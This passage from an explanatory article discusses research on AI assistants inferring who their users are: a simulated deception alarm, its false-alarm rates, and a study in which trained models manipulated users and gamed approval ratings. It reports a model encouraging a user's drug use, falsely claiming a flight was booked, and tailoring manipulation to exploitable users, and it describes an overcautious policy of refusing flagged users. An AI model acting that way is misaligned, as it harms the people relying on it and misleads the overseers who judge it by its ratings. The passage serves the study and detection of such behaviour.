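
The genuinely random sender in the ultimatum game is most like an honest user, because the receiver's belief about it is correct. Even with loose settings, the alarm reduced the receiver's average reward with this sender from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. The chance of a false alarm was below one half with both settings at 0.1, but a false alarm was almost certain with strict settings. Alon and colleagues describe the alarm as overly aggressive.

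Much of this happens because the check is repeated every round. At a setting of 0.1, the reward check accepts only totals between the 10th and 90th percentiles of simulated totals, so it rejects an honest sender one time in five. If the 12 rounds were independent, only 7 per cent of honest senders would pass them all. The actual figure is higher because the totals overlap from one round to the next, but a type that fails once stays rejected. The check also rejects totals that are too high, so an honest sender can fail by being generous. Alon and colleagues note that the alarm could respond only to low totals. They also suggest replacing its yes-or-no result with a measure of how well each type fits.

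False alarms are a bigger problem for an assistant because most users are honest. Suppose that one user in 50 is trying to mislead the assistant, and that the alarm catches all of these users but also goes off for 40 per cent of honest ones. About 95 per cent of flagged users would then be honest. If the alarm went off for only 5 per cent of honest users, 71 per cent of flagged users would still be honest.

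How much this matters depends on the protective policy. An office assistant that copied the receiver would refuse to help a flagged user for the rest of the session, and it might do this to someone who had only filed documents in an unusual way. In his interview with AIhub, Alon describes a gentler response, treating a person you keep failing to predict as you would treat anyone else. In the contract example, this means acting on the prior, so the flagged user loses only the benefit of personalised help, worth 0.27 on average. That would not deter a determined deceiver, but most office work involves little deception. An assistant that can approve payments has more reason for a strict policy, and should ask a person to check flagged cases.

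### Keeping the inference and limiting its use

Assistants need to model their users to help them honestly, even though the same inference makes manipulation possible. An assistant must recognize who is misinformed before it can give them the hint, and a chatbot therapist must recognize who depends on it too much before it can take extra care with them. In Williams and colleagues' study, the model encouraged a user's drug use in response to cues that a good therapist would take as a warning.

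The reply is sound if the assistant's objective is good. But the example of the 2 per cent showed that an assistant's ability to tell users apart can change which behaviour training favours. How much an assistant should infer about people therefore depends on how far its designers can trust the reward they train it on. If they train it on quick approval, it is safer for the assistant to know less about the people giving that approval.

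Paid raters have one advantage here. The model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Designers who use ratings from users could collect some of them later, once people know how things turned out. A false claim that a flight is booked earns a good rating only until the user looks for the ticket. Delay would help less with advice whose harm takes years to appear, or with a user who never learns that they were talked out of something.

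Designers can also test for targeting. Williams and colleagues gave a trained model two copies of a user that differed only in character traits and compared its replies. The assistant may reasonably explain things differently to the two, but the facts and warnings should be the same. The test conversations need to resemble those used in training, since general tests missed the problem. Another language model can do some of the checking, but in the study, models used this way detected harmful replies in the therapy and political conversations and often missed the subtler manipulation in the booking and advice ones.

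Alon and colleagues propose using their alarm on language models. It would compare a model's output with the output expected in that context, and block people who use the model to manipulate others. They have tested the alarm only on simulated players in the two games. Ordinary conversation is far more varied than 12 offers of money, so typical behavior would be harder to define, and false alarms would need to be much rarer.
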